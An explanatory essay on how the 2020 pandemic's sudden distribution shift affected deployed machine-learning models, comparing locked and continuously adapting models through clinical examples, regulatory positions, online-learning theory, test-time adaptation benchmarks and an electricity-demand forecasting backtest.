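# What the Pandemic of 2020 Showed About Machine-Learning Models That Keep Adapting in Use

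## The shock of 2020 and the ways a deployed model can change

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into predictions using numbers, called parameters, that are set by fitting the model to past data. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, grid operators to forecast electricity demand, banks to catch fraudulent payments, and shops to decide what to stock. All of these uses depend on new data resembling the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it receives in use. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic caused a large distribution shift in many fields within weeks. This episode is relevant to the proposal that a deployed model, meaning one already in use, is safer under sudden change if it keeps adapting after its release than if it stays fixed.

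Online shopping shows how quickly behaviour changed. According to *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Heaven, 2020), products related to the virus took over the ten most common Amazon search terms in several countries in less than a week at the end of February. Toilet paper, masks and hand sanitiser replaced phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. The pattern then kept changing. Rael Cline, who runs the advertising consultancy that charted those searches, complained that customers wanted toilet paper one week and puzzles or gym equipment the next, a remark repeated in Robitzki's *Fried Circuits*.

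Models usually go out of date more slowly than that. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the example of heart-disease models whose risk estimates went wrong as doctors prescribed more statins. When drift is slow, last month's data are still a fair guide to next month, so refitting the model now and then keeps it fairly accurate. After a sudden break, data from before it are a bad guide. Suppose a model learns from the past two years of data, called its training window. A week after a break, only seven of the 730 days in the window, about one per cent, reflect the new conditions.

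Sudden breaks also happen without pandemics. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe a change in American billing codes after which recorded cases of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. But a hospital can read about a billing change and prepare for it, whereas the break of 2020 came with no such description and altered many inputs at once.

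### Three kinds of shift

A hospital model might estimate the probability that a new patient has bacterial pneumonia, using the patient's age, temperature, cough and chest X-ray. Here x stands for these inputs and y for whether the patient has bacterial pneumonia.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while p(y | x), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, if people with mild coughs stay at home, the patients who still come to the hospital are older and sicker. A 75-year-old with a high fever is just as likely to have bacterial pneumonia as before, but the hospital now has many more such patients. The model's predictions get worse only if its training data included too few of them.

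The outcome can also become more common or rarer, which the technical literature calls label shift or prior probability shift. Here p(y) changes while p(x | y), what the disease looks like in those who have it, does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and used during an outbreak, when a patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia. Bayes' rule shows how the probability changes. If 10 per cent of patients have the disease, the odds are 1 to 9. A set of symptoms four times as common among the sick as among the well raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 40 per cent, the same symptoms give a probability of 73 per cent. The outbreak multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor of six, so the order of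 patients from least to most likely to have the disease does not change.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same input now means something else. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) has a neat example: hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards be COVID-19. No single factor repairs this. The right probability of bacterial pneumonia falls for patients with hazy patches and stays put for the rest, so the order of patients changes too. (A change in prevalence also moves p(y | x). What separates it from concept drift is that the disease still looks the same.)

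Real episodes mix the three. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) cites the trouble that hospital occupancy models had in the pandemic as an example of concept drift. Admissions moved sharply towards high-risk patients and people with milder illness stayed away, which sounds at least as much like covariate shift. In practice, the label matters less than whether the old ranking of patients still held.

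### Ranking and probability

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 10 per cent turn out to have the outcome.

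A model can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have bacterial pneumonia. The model gives each of those 200 a probability of 90 per cent and each of the other 800 a probability of 60 per cent. All 160,000 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 1. But the probabilities imply 660 cases instead of 200, with 480 of them among the 800 patients who don't have the disease. If the hospital sends an alert at anything above 50 per cent, staff get 1,000 alerts, 800 of them false. Moving the threshold to 75 per cent, or correcting the probabilities, would eliminate the false alerts without changing the model. *Calibration*, a methods paper on clinical prediction, notes that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. A study of 2020 that reports only a steady AUROC may therefore have missed a decline in calibration.

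### What people can do with a model after a shift

The possible responses, in rough order of how much changes, are these.

1. Leave the model alone. A static model keeps its parameters fixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, calls this "locked": in the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019), a locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it gets the same input.
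2. Feed it fresher inputs. Control Tower, the Mayo Clinic model that Faust and colleagues maintain, predicts which inpatients need palliative care. It recomputes every patient's score on new data every four hours, with the same parameters each time.
3. Recalibrate, that is, correct the output probabilities and leave the model beneath them unchanged. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this first when a disease becomes more or less common.
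4. Retrain on a schedule, fitting the model again on newer data every month or year whether or not anything seems wrong.
5. Retrain when an alarm fires. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) mentions drift in the data as one possible trigger.
6. Update continuously. In online adaptation, software changes the parameters as new data arrive, and no person decides at each step.
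7. Switch it off, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with a sepsis alert in April 2020.

Sometimes the right response is to fix the input data rather than change the model in any of the seven ways. The Mayo team noticed a gradual decline in troponin tests, which check the blood for signs of heart damage, among Control Tower's inputs. The laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that was not in the training data, and the team solved the problem by linking the new code to the old input. An automatic update could have adapted the model to the faulty data.

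The second response causes a good deal of confusion because a static model with recent inputs can look adaptive. For example, a static model might forecast tomorrow's number of inpatients as today's number plus a fixed correction for the day of the week. If occupancy falls from 500 to 300, its forecast follows within a day, although its parameters haven't changed. A static model that uses only the calendar keeps forecasting 500. An adaptive model's advantage over a static one therefore depends heavily on which kind of static model it is compared with. The model with recent inputs still has a weakness, because its weekday correction was estimated before the break and new inputs don't update it.

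### When the answers arrive late

A model needs the true outcomes of its predictions to correct itself. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known. The outcome of a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand is known tomorrow, but a prediction of death within thirty days can take up to thirty days to check. For patients admitted on 15 March 2020, the full outcomes were not known until 14 April. Until then the only new outcomes available were early deaths, and a model that learned from those alone would have overestimated the risk.

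Some teams never learn whether their model's predictions were right. Faust and colleagues planned a separate data pipeline to record whether Control Tower's patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. They instead monitored the distribution of predicted probabilities, which can show that something has changed but not whether the predictions have become wrong.

The outcomes that do arrive may also be unreliable. CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* points out that pandemic policy changed how many people fell ill, but also how many tests there were and who got them. A model of infections was therefore learning from test data while the way that data was collected kept changing.

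If only prevalence has changed, developers can estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs without waiting for new diagnoses. Suppose that on old data a model flags 80 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. With 10 per cent of patients sick, it flags 17 per cent of everyone. If it now flags 38 per cent, then the new share of sick patients, q, must satisfy 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.38, which gives q = 0.4. The method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* is based on this idea, and it works even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) instead calibrates the predictions first and then estimates the new proportions from them. Both methods assume that the disease looks the same as before. If the extra flags come from COVID-19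 patients whose X-rays resemble bacterial pneumonia, the equation still gives 40 per cent, which is wrong.

### The claim in three versions

The claim that adaptation makes a deployed model safer can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most modest claim for adapting models is that they regain their accuracy sooner after a change. The main official statement of this claim is the FDA's 2019 paper, which describes technologies that can "adapt and optimize device performance in real-time". *Machine learning in patient flow*, a review of hospital logistics, discusses a case closer to that of 2020. It states that continual learning could let clinical models adjust automatically to a newly emerging disease. The same passage warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites the old.

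A stronger claim is that adaptation reduces harm. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that locked algorithms are not inherently safer, and could do more damage than adaptive ones if outdated training data cause them to misguide patient care.

People imply the third version, that adaptation needs less human attention, more often than they argue for it. A summary on the legal site JD Supra of the FDA paper describes adaptive algorithms as learning "without manual modification". This is appealing in a crisis, when fewer people may be available to fix models. Faust and colleagues report that pandemic furloughs among IT staff stretched repairs that normally took a day to as much as a week. They say some teams have succeeded with software that detects shifts and retrains the model by itself, but they think even this needs some human monitoring.

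Critics of adaptive models worry about changes that nobody has checked. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, who develop updating methods themselves, warn in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021) of over-updating, where a model fits noise in the latest data. The *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a 2025 expert meeting on heart safety in clinical trials, recommended that once a model's training is acceptable, it be frozen until the next planned version. The ethics paper *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* argues that using a system that keeps learning from patients amounts to experimenting on them, so regulators should treat those patients as research subjects.

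In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) reject the choice between locked and adaptive models. They argue that the main dangers, including concept drift and covariate shift, arise with both, and that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring rather than on approving plans for future changes. This seems right, but monitoring only establishes that something is wrong, and a person or a piece of software still has to choose among the seven responses.

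Regulators have mostly chosen locked models. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the Chinese and Japanese agencies tend to approve locked versions, which gives certainty about the product but sacrifices some of its abilities. In the United States, Gerke and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, observed that all the software of this kind the FDA had reviewed by then was locked. The pandemic therefore could not test an FDA-cleared medical device that learned continuously, because none existed. The FDA's 2024 guidance, reissued in August 2025, lets manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance, including automatic ones. It also says that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit their range.

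### Why a more accurate model may not be a safer one

The first two versions of the claim differ because a more accurate model is not always safer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have sepsis. A model that never raises an alert classifies 99 per cent of patients correctly but misses every case. A model that finds 80 of the 100 cases and raises 500 false alarms classifies 94.8 per cent correctly, and most doctors would much rather have it. But if a shift in the data doubles the false alarms, staff must answer more than thirteen alerts for each real case instead of about seven, and at some point they stop answering. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on the diagnosis of appendicitis in children, separates four questions: whether the probabilities are right, whether acting on them does more good than harm, where to set the threshold, and what then happens to patients. Most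 studies of model performance address the first question, or only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

Averages can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* tested a model built to predict older people's risk of falls on younger patients of mental health and learning disability services. AUROC was 0.825 in the original group and a still respectable 0.777 in the new one, but 0.696 among people with learning disabilities. The study concludes that recalibration alone may not be enough for them. An update that improves the overall figure could leave the model no better, or even worse, for such a group, which may be too small to noticeably affect that figure.

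Updates are also hard to undo. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84, and found that they gave the same individuals very different risks. An update can therefore leave a model's overall score unchanged and still change which patients get treatment. Engineers who have kept the old parameters can restore them in minutes, but they cannot reverse the decisions doctors made in the meantime. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to commit in advance to withholding any update that fails testing. This rule is sensible, but testing requires cases with known outcomes from patients like the current ones, and very few exist in the first weeks after a sudden change.

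## What theory and benchmark tests predict after a sudden break

Exponential smoothing is one of the simplest forms of online adaptation. It corrects an estimate by a fixed share of the latest error:

new estimate = old estimate + a × error

The error is the latest observed value minus the old estimate, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the estimate never changes, as in a static model. At a = 1 tomorrow's forecast is today's value. Larger models have thousands or millions of parameters instead of one, but the methods that update them have a similar setting, the learning rate, and engineers face the same choice when they set it.

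Suppose a town's electricity demand averages 100 units a day, with random daily noise whose standard deviation is 2, and the average drops overnight to 85. Ignoring noise, the first day's forecast is 15 units too high however fast the model adapts. Each update then removes a share a of the remaining error, so the error after n updates is 15 × (1 − a)ⁿ. With a = 0.1, that is about 7.2 units after 7 updates and 3.4 after 14. With a = 0.5, it is about 0.1 after 7.

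The fast setting does worse in calm times because it also reacts to noise. The noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 × √(a/(2 − a)), which is about 0.46 for a = 0.1 and 1.15 for a = 0.5. The effect on forecasts is modest. A typical forecast error rises from 2.05 to 2.31, since most of it comes from the next day's noise, which no method can predict. But the cost recurs every day, and breaks are rare. In squared errors, the fast setting loses about 1.1 on each calm day and saves about 880 at the break, so it comes out ahead only if such a drop happens more often than about once in 790 days. A forecaster who chose a by testing it on several calm years would therefore have ended up with a slow model. (The Kalman filter, a standard forecasting method, recalculates a at each step, but it too needs an estimate of how much the target tends to move.)

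### Late outcomes and short shocks

If the demand figures arrive 14 days late, every forecast is 15 too high for the first two weeks, whether a is 0.1, 0.5 or 1, because the model has not yet received any data from after the drop. The choice of a affects the error only after that. Three weeks after the break, the fast model's error has fallen to about 0.1, while the slow model's is still 7.2.

The fast model does worse if the shock is short. Suppose demand returns to 100 after 14 days, just as the delayed figures from the shock start to arrive. The fast model then cuts its forecast to 85, which is 15 too low, after forecasting 15 too high during the shock. A static model that kept forecasting 100 is wrong only during the shock. The table shows the sum of the daily errors over the whole episode, ignoring noise.

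| Length of shock | Outcomes arrive | Static model | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | next day | 210 | 231 | 60 |
| 14 days | 14 days later still | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| 60 days | next day | 900 | 300 | 60 |
| 60 days | 14 days later still | 900 | 718 | 480 |

In the second row, both adaptive models do exactly twice as badly as the static one. The value of a affects only the timing of the second set of errors. The fast model makes large errors for a few weeks, while the slow one makes smaller errors that take much longer to fade.

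When outcomes arrive promptly, the fast model is also wrong twice, but so briefly that it beats the static model if the shock lasts at least four days. With the 14-day delay, it beats the static model only if the shock lasts more than about 32 days. The slow model can lose to the static one even when outcomes arrive promptly (first row), because its forecast has moved most of the way down by the time demand goes back up. Whether fast adaptation helps therefore depends on how long the shock lasts compared with the label delay, and in the first weeks of a crisis nobody knows how long the shock will last.

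### Guarantees for tracking a moving target

Computer scientists have proved limits on how badly an adaptive model can do, even when the data are as awkward as possible. In their standard set-up, the model makes a prediction each day, then learns the outcome and incurs a loss, such as the size of its error. Regret is the model's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison sequence of predictions:

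regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

Here xₜ is the model's prediction on day t, uₜ is the comparison prediction, and fₜ gives the loss. Static regret uses the same u every day. This is a weak standard after a break, because no single prediction is accurate both before and after it. Tracking regret, also called dynamic regret, lets the comparison prediction change over time. In the electricity example, the comparison prediction would be 100 before the drop and 85 afterwards.

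*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gives an early result for a program that chooses among n competing forecasters, or "experts". It compares the program with someone who knows in hindsight which expert to follow in each period. If the best expert changes k times over ℓ days, the program's extra loss is at most of the order of k log n + k log(ℓ/k). Roughly speaking, each change adds loss because the program has to find out which expert is now best and when the switch happened. The bound for ten changes is nearly ten times the bound for one. Because the comparison covers only the experts in the pool, a program can track the best of them closely and still forecast badly if they all learned from pre-pandemic data.

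When the target can take any value, the regret an algorithm can guarantee depends on the total distance the target moves, called its path length, P. One overnight drop of 15 gives P = 15. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(T(1 + P)) over T days, and presented one that achieves this bound. The algorithm runs many copies of a simple learner at once, each with a different learning rate, and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done well. In the electricity example, this would be like running a = 0.1 and a = 0.5 together and shifting weight towards the second after the drop.

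Better guarantees exist for some kinds of loss, including squared error. In *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a simple method whose regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is of order T^(1/3) × P^(2/3), which is about the best possible. Eight times as much movement raises this bound about fourfold. If the target keeps moving by a similar amount every day, P grows as fast as T, and the guaranteed regret per day never shrinks. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) calls it well known that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

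These results are real achievements, since the algorithms need no warning of when the target will move. But they guarantee little about the days after a sudden break. With all its constants included, the bound of Zhang and colleagues is about 3,000 for a year with one drop of 15, forecasts restricted to between 80 and 120, and absolute error as the loss. That is enough to allow an error of 15 on each of 200 days. Real performance would usually be far better (smoothing with a = 0.5 accumulates an error of only 30 in this example), but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

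Path length also doesn't measure how sudden a change is. A fall of 15 overnight and a fall of 1 a day for 15 days both have P = 15, though a grid operator can prepare only for the gradual one.

Another problem is that regret is a total, and therefore in effect an average. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) interprets low dynamic regret as a statement about an algorithm's average loss. Two weeks of forecasts that are 15 too high add only 0.58 to the average daily error over a year, much less than the ordinary noise. If those two weeks cause a blackout, the average does not reflect the harm. Harm also often has a threshold. A hospital with ten spare beds can absorb an underestimate of eight patients on each of two separate days, but not an underestimate of sixteen on one day.

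Some regret bounds apply to short stretches as well as to the whole year. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the length of each period between changes. This bound is useful over months, but for a period of one day it is at least on the order of a full day's loss. That is hard to avoid, because the algorithm has no information about the break on the first day.

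All these results also assume that the outcome arrives right after the prediction. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025), for example, drops this assumption and analyses a learner that receives the true label for day t only some days later. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret when the data come from one unchanging source. Delay multiplies the regret when the data can change arbitrarily, which seems closer to what happens in a pandemic.

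### How quickly an alarm can go off

A model could learn slowly until an alarm indicates a break, instead of learning fast all the time. In the electricity example, an alarm on the first day would let the model discard its old data and average only the new. After seven days, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.76, and no error from the old level remains. This method adapts nearly as quickly as a = 0.5 and loses almost no accuracy in calm times. A person who knows the date of a lockdown can mark the break directly, so the model doesn't have to detect it.

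An alarm sensitive enough to go off quickly also goes off when nothing has happened. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with CUSUM, a classic detection method. CUSUM calculates how much more likely each new observation is under the changed conditions than under the old ones. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score, which cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In their example, the average of very noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations late. Lowering the threshold to 1 would bring the alarm sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

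If false alarms must be rare, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

log(average time between false alarms) / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data look before and after the change. For a shift in the average of normally distributed data, D is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance. If the operator tolerates one false alarm every ten years, a drop of 15 in the electricity example gives a figure of 0.3 days, so the alarm can go off on the first day. For a drop of 1, which would happen if one customer in fifteen cut demand by 15 per cent, the figure is about 66 days. Accepting a false alarm every hundred days reduces it only to 37.

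The formula is optimistic because it assumes the designers know in advance what the data will look like after the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no method is best for every possible date of change. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging methods by their worst-case delay instead, and CUSUM does very well by that standard.

Breaks on the scale of 2020 were probably easy to detect, at least where data arrived promptly. Changes in a small group of patients or customers are harder to detect and can go unnoticed for months because the overall figures look normal. When detection relies on prediction errors, late labels delay it just as they delay learning. Monitoring the inputs can avoid this delay, but it does not show whether the predictions are now wrong.

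### Adapting without outcomes

Label delay would matter much less if a model could adapt using its inputs alone, as test-time adaptation tries to do. Researchers have tested this approach mainly on image classifiers. Tent, which many other methods build on, adjusts some of the model's parameters after each batch of images to make its predictions more confident. This helps if the predictions are mostly right, but otherwise it reinforces the mistakes, and the next update starts from a worse model.

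Until 2023, most tests were too short to show where this leads. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a longer benchmark. It has 27 runs, one for each combination of three levels of difficulty, three speeds and three orders. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the benchmark's predecessor. Every image has two kinds of corruption, such as blur and digital noise, and over successive images one fades out while the other grows. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

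| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Rescaling only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips images for which the model's predictions are uncertain or which resemble earlier ones. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the original parameters every 1,000 updates. Press and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation, and Tent collapsed at every level. EATA did not collapse here, but it did when they tried it with a vision transformer, a different type of network. On the medium level, it scored 38.5 per cent, against 42.0 per cent without adaptation.

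"Rescaling only", in the second row, recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch but leaves the network's learned parameters unchanged. It therefore cannot accumulate errors, and it resembles a static model with fresh inputs more than a model that keeps learning. It beat the unadapted model at every level.

On the older and shorter benchmark, which switches abruptly from one corruption to the next, ETA scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent without adaptation. Adaptation can therefore help a great deal after a sudden change, but a short test misses the later decline. Resets work because ETA gains accuracy faster than it loses it. It reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates. A website might collect that many images quickly, but a hospital department that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 125 days.

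Work from 2026 suggests that collapse remains a problem. Many methods use two copies of the model, a "teacher" whose predictions guide the updates of a "student". After each update, the teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the student's. This is exponential smoothing again, typically with a = 0.001. Developers expected it to keep the teacher steady, but Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that it only delays collapse. The original parameters make up 37 per cent of the teacher's smoothed average after 1,000 updates and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of what the student has learned, including its errors.

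They tested four such methods on five long series of images with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, accuracy ended at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted model. When they froze the teacher at its original parameters, accuracy ended that far below in only 3 of the 40. One simple method scored 27.3 per cent on a standard series with a moving teacher and 28.8 per cent with a frozen one. When they repeated the series 20 times, it scored 7.9 per cent with the moving teacher and 31.3 per cent with the frozen one.

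Sójka and colleagues report that freezing the teacher limits adaptation to rapid shifts, which is another form of the smoothing trade-off. For CoTTA, the best method on one of the long series, freezing the teacher cut accuracy from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent. They also counted the images that the original model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong. With CoTTA's moving teacher this number kept rising even while overall accuracy was high, and with a frozen teacher it stayed level. For a hospital this count may matter more than average accuracy, because doctors have learned which cases they can trust the old model with.

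*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tried to improve on fixed resets. Its system resets when the model's predictions concentrate in a few categories more than usual, a common sign of collapse. It also resets only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin. On the hard level of the benchmark by Press and colleagues, this raised accuracy to 22.2 per cent, from 15.4 with fixed resets. In a test where the corruptions changed at irregular intervals, fixed resets lowered the underlying method's accuracy from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent, while the new system raised it to 21.6.

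Even at 22 per cent, the model gets nearly four images in five wrong. In the main comparison by Lim and colleagues, seven of the twelve methods (counting variants) that used neither their resets nor RDumb's did worse on the hard level than no adaptation. One of the seven, EATA, scored 0.8 per cent, although Press and colleagues had measured 8.7 per cent on the same level. The two teams' figures for RDumb almost agree, at 9.8 and 9.6 per cent. The success of EATA, the more elaborate method, seems to depend on details of the software or settings, which is a concern for anyone who would have to choose them before a crisis.

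A more basic reason for caution in applying these results to 2020 is that the correct answers stay the same in all these tests, as when a photo of a dog in fog is still a photo of a dog. Returning to the original model makes sense under this kind of change, called covariate shift, but it may not under concept drift, where the correct answers themselves change. Without new diagnoses, a model cannot learn that hazy patches on an X-ray now often indicate COVID-19, and a reset restores the outdated rule. The alarm used by Lim and colleagues could also trigger needless resets in an outbreak, when predictions may cluster in one category because most patients really do have the same disease. They argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and extra resets even improved accuracy in their tests, but the original model was never out of date in those tests.

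### Forgetting and recovery

An adaptive model risks catastrophic forgetting even when the true outcomes are known. *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* (Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that finds lesions in chest scans. After an update on COVID-19 cases, the model may recognise COVID-19 lesions but no longer recognise those from bacterial pneumonia. Patients with bacterial pneumonia keep arriving during a pandemic, so the loss matters immediately, and it matters more when the pandemic recedes.

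Smoothing forgets in the same way. After 7 updates with a = 0.5, data from before the break make up less than 1 per cent of the estimate. This is harmless when the model estimates a single number, because it can relearn the old level as fast as it lost it. A model that must recognise many diseases can forget more, and may see few examples from which to relearn the rarer ones.

To measure forgetting, Babendererde and colleagues had several simulated institutions jointly train models on photographs of faces and images of prostate tissue, without pooling their data. They then continued the training on versions with added blur, noise or stains, and checked how performance on the clean images changed. The loss from altering everyone's data partway through training correlated closely with the loss from altering only some institutions' data from the start, at above 0.94 on average. More surprisingly,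 a moderate mixture of the two kinds of alteration sometimes improved performance. In rehearsal, a standard remedy for forgetting, engineers store some old cases and mix them into later training. After a sudden break, these old cases protect against forgetting but also slow down learning where the meaning of the inputs has changed.

In tests by Lim and colleagues, a model gained accuracy by keeping some of what it had learned. The tests repeated the same four corruptions 20 times in a row. With fixed full resets, accuracy was about the same on the first pass (35.6 per cent) as on the last (35.8 per cent). With partial resets on demand, it rose from 35.7 to 43.0 per cent. A model that retains what it learned from earlier episodes has an advantage over one that starts afresh each time if conditions come and go, as they did with successive waves of infection.

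None of this shows that training on the latest data is generally better when outcomes are available. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared 13 training methods on five sets of real data covering years or decades, including hospital records, satellite images and news headlines. In the main test, they trained each model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. Performance fell by 20 per cent on average, and no method was consistently better than ordinary training on all the earlier data at once.

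Methods that trained on the years in order, and so favoured the most recent, had mixed results. They sorted research papers by title with about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary training. But for predicting deaths in hospital, the simplest of these methods had an AUROC of 0.634 and one designed to prevent forgetting had 0.621, compared with 0.729 for ordinary training. The results were mostly similar in a second test, in which Yao and colleagues updated the models as new data came in.

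Wild-Time is only indirect evidence about 2020, because Yao and colleagues left out sudden shifts. They reasoned that models can extrapolate better from gradual trends, and that other benchmarks already covered abrupt changes. If favouring recent data gave no consistent advantage even on gradual trends, it is hard to assume one after a sudden break, when the newest training data may still come from before the break.

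## Tests on past data: electricity demand in lockdown

Forecasting electricity demand during the 2020 lockdowns gave adaptive models close to ideal conditions, because actual demand was known promptly and stayed lower for weeks. Accuracy matters because operators can store little electricity and have to match production to consumption at all times. Researchers have mostly studied this case with backtests, which run a method over past data in time order and give it only what was available at each date.

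The most detailed backtest is by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. All three worked at Électricité de France (EDF), France's main electricity supplier. They fitted their models to national demand from January 2012 to August 2019 and then forecast demand up to 7 June 2020.

### The additive model

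EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalised additive model, which adds up the separate effects of its inputs:

demand = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of time of year + effect of yesterday's demand + … + noise

An effect can be a curve as well as a straight line. A straight line could not describe the effect of temperature, because demand rises in cold weather with electric heating and in hot weather with cooling. The fitting method penalises sharp bends so that the curves don't follow the noise. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of the 48 half-hours of the day. The inputs were the day of the week, the time of year, the long-term trend, several versions of the temperature, and demand at the same time one day and one week earlier.

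This model is static, with fixed parameters, but it receives fresh inputs. Its average error was 1.39 per cent from September 2019 to mid-March 2020 and 4.83 per cent from 16 March to 15 April. Its forecasts fell with demand, but not far enough, because the weekly pattern it had learned was out of date. Demand on Mondays is normally well above weekend levels. In lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, but the model kept forecasting the usual Monday rise.

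### How the Kalman filter updates the model

A few days of lockdown data are not enough to re-estimate all the curves, so Obst and colleagues froze the shapes of the curves and put an adjustable multiplier on each effect. Lowering a multiplier by a tenth shrinks the whole effect by a tenth. Each model then had only ten numbers to update, which together are called the state.

The Kalman filter updates the state after each observation. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, θ, the average level of demand. The filter also keeps a variance, P, which measures how uncertain θ is. Its two settings are σ², the variance of the daily noise, and Q, the variance of the daily change in the true level. The filter goes through five steps each day.

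1. Forecast that demand will equal θ.
2. Observe the actual demand and subtract the forecast to get the error.
3. Calculate the gain, K = P / (P + σ²).
4. Replace θ with θ + K × error.
5. Replace P with P − K × P + Q.

Step 4 is exponential smoothing with the gain K in place of a. K is large when θ is uncertain compared with the noise. Step 5 reduces the uncertainty because there is one more observation, then adds some back because the true level may have moved. With ten multipliers, P becomes a ten-by-ten table, and the filter makes the largest changes to multipliers that are uncertain and had large effects that day.

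Obst and colleagues tried several settings. In one, the state is constant, so Q is zero. If P starts equal to σ², the gain is 1/2 on the first day, then 1/3, then 1/4, so θ is roughly the plain average of all the data so far. By March 2020, after about 3,000 days, the gain is about 1/3,000. If demand then drops from 100 to 85, the forecast falls by only 0.15 in a month.

With a changing state, Q is above zero, so the gain can't shrink to zero. If Q is 1/256 of σ², the gain settles at about 0.06, and a week after the same drop the forecast is still 9.7 too high. Obst and colleagues chose the values of Q that best explained the data up to August 2019. Those were calm years, so the smoothing trade-off favoured slow adaptation.

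A marked break is a date on which people set the model to learn faster because the world has changed. Obst and colleagues did this by raising Q to the filter's initial level of uncertainty for one day, at the start of the lockdown. In the one-number example, this returns the gain to about 1/2, and a filter with a constant state is then only 1.9 too high after a week.

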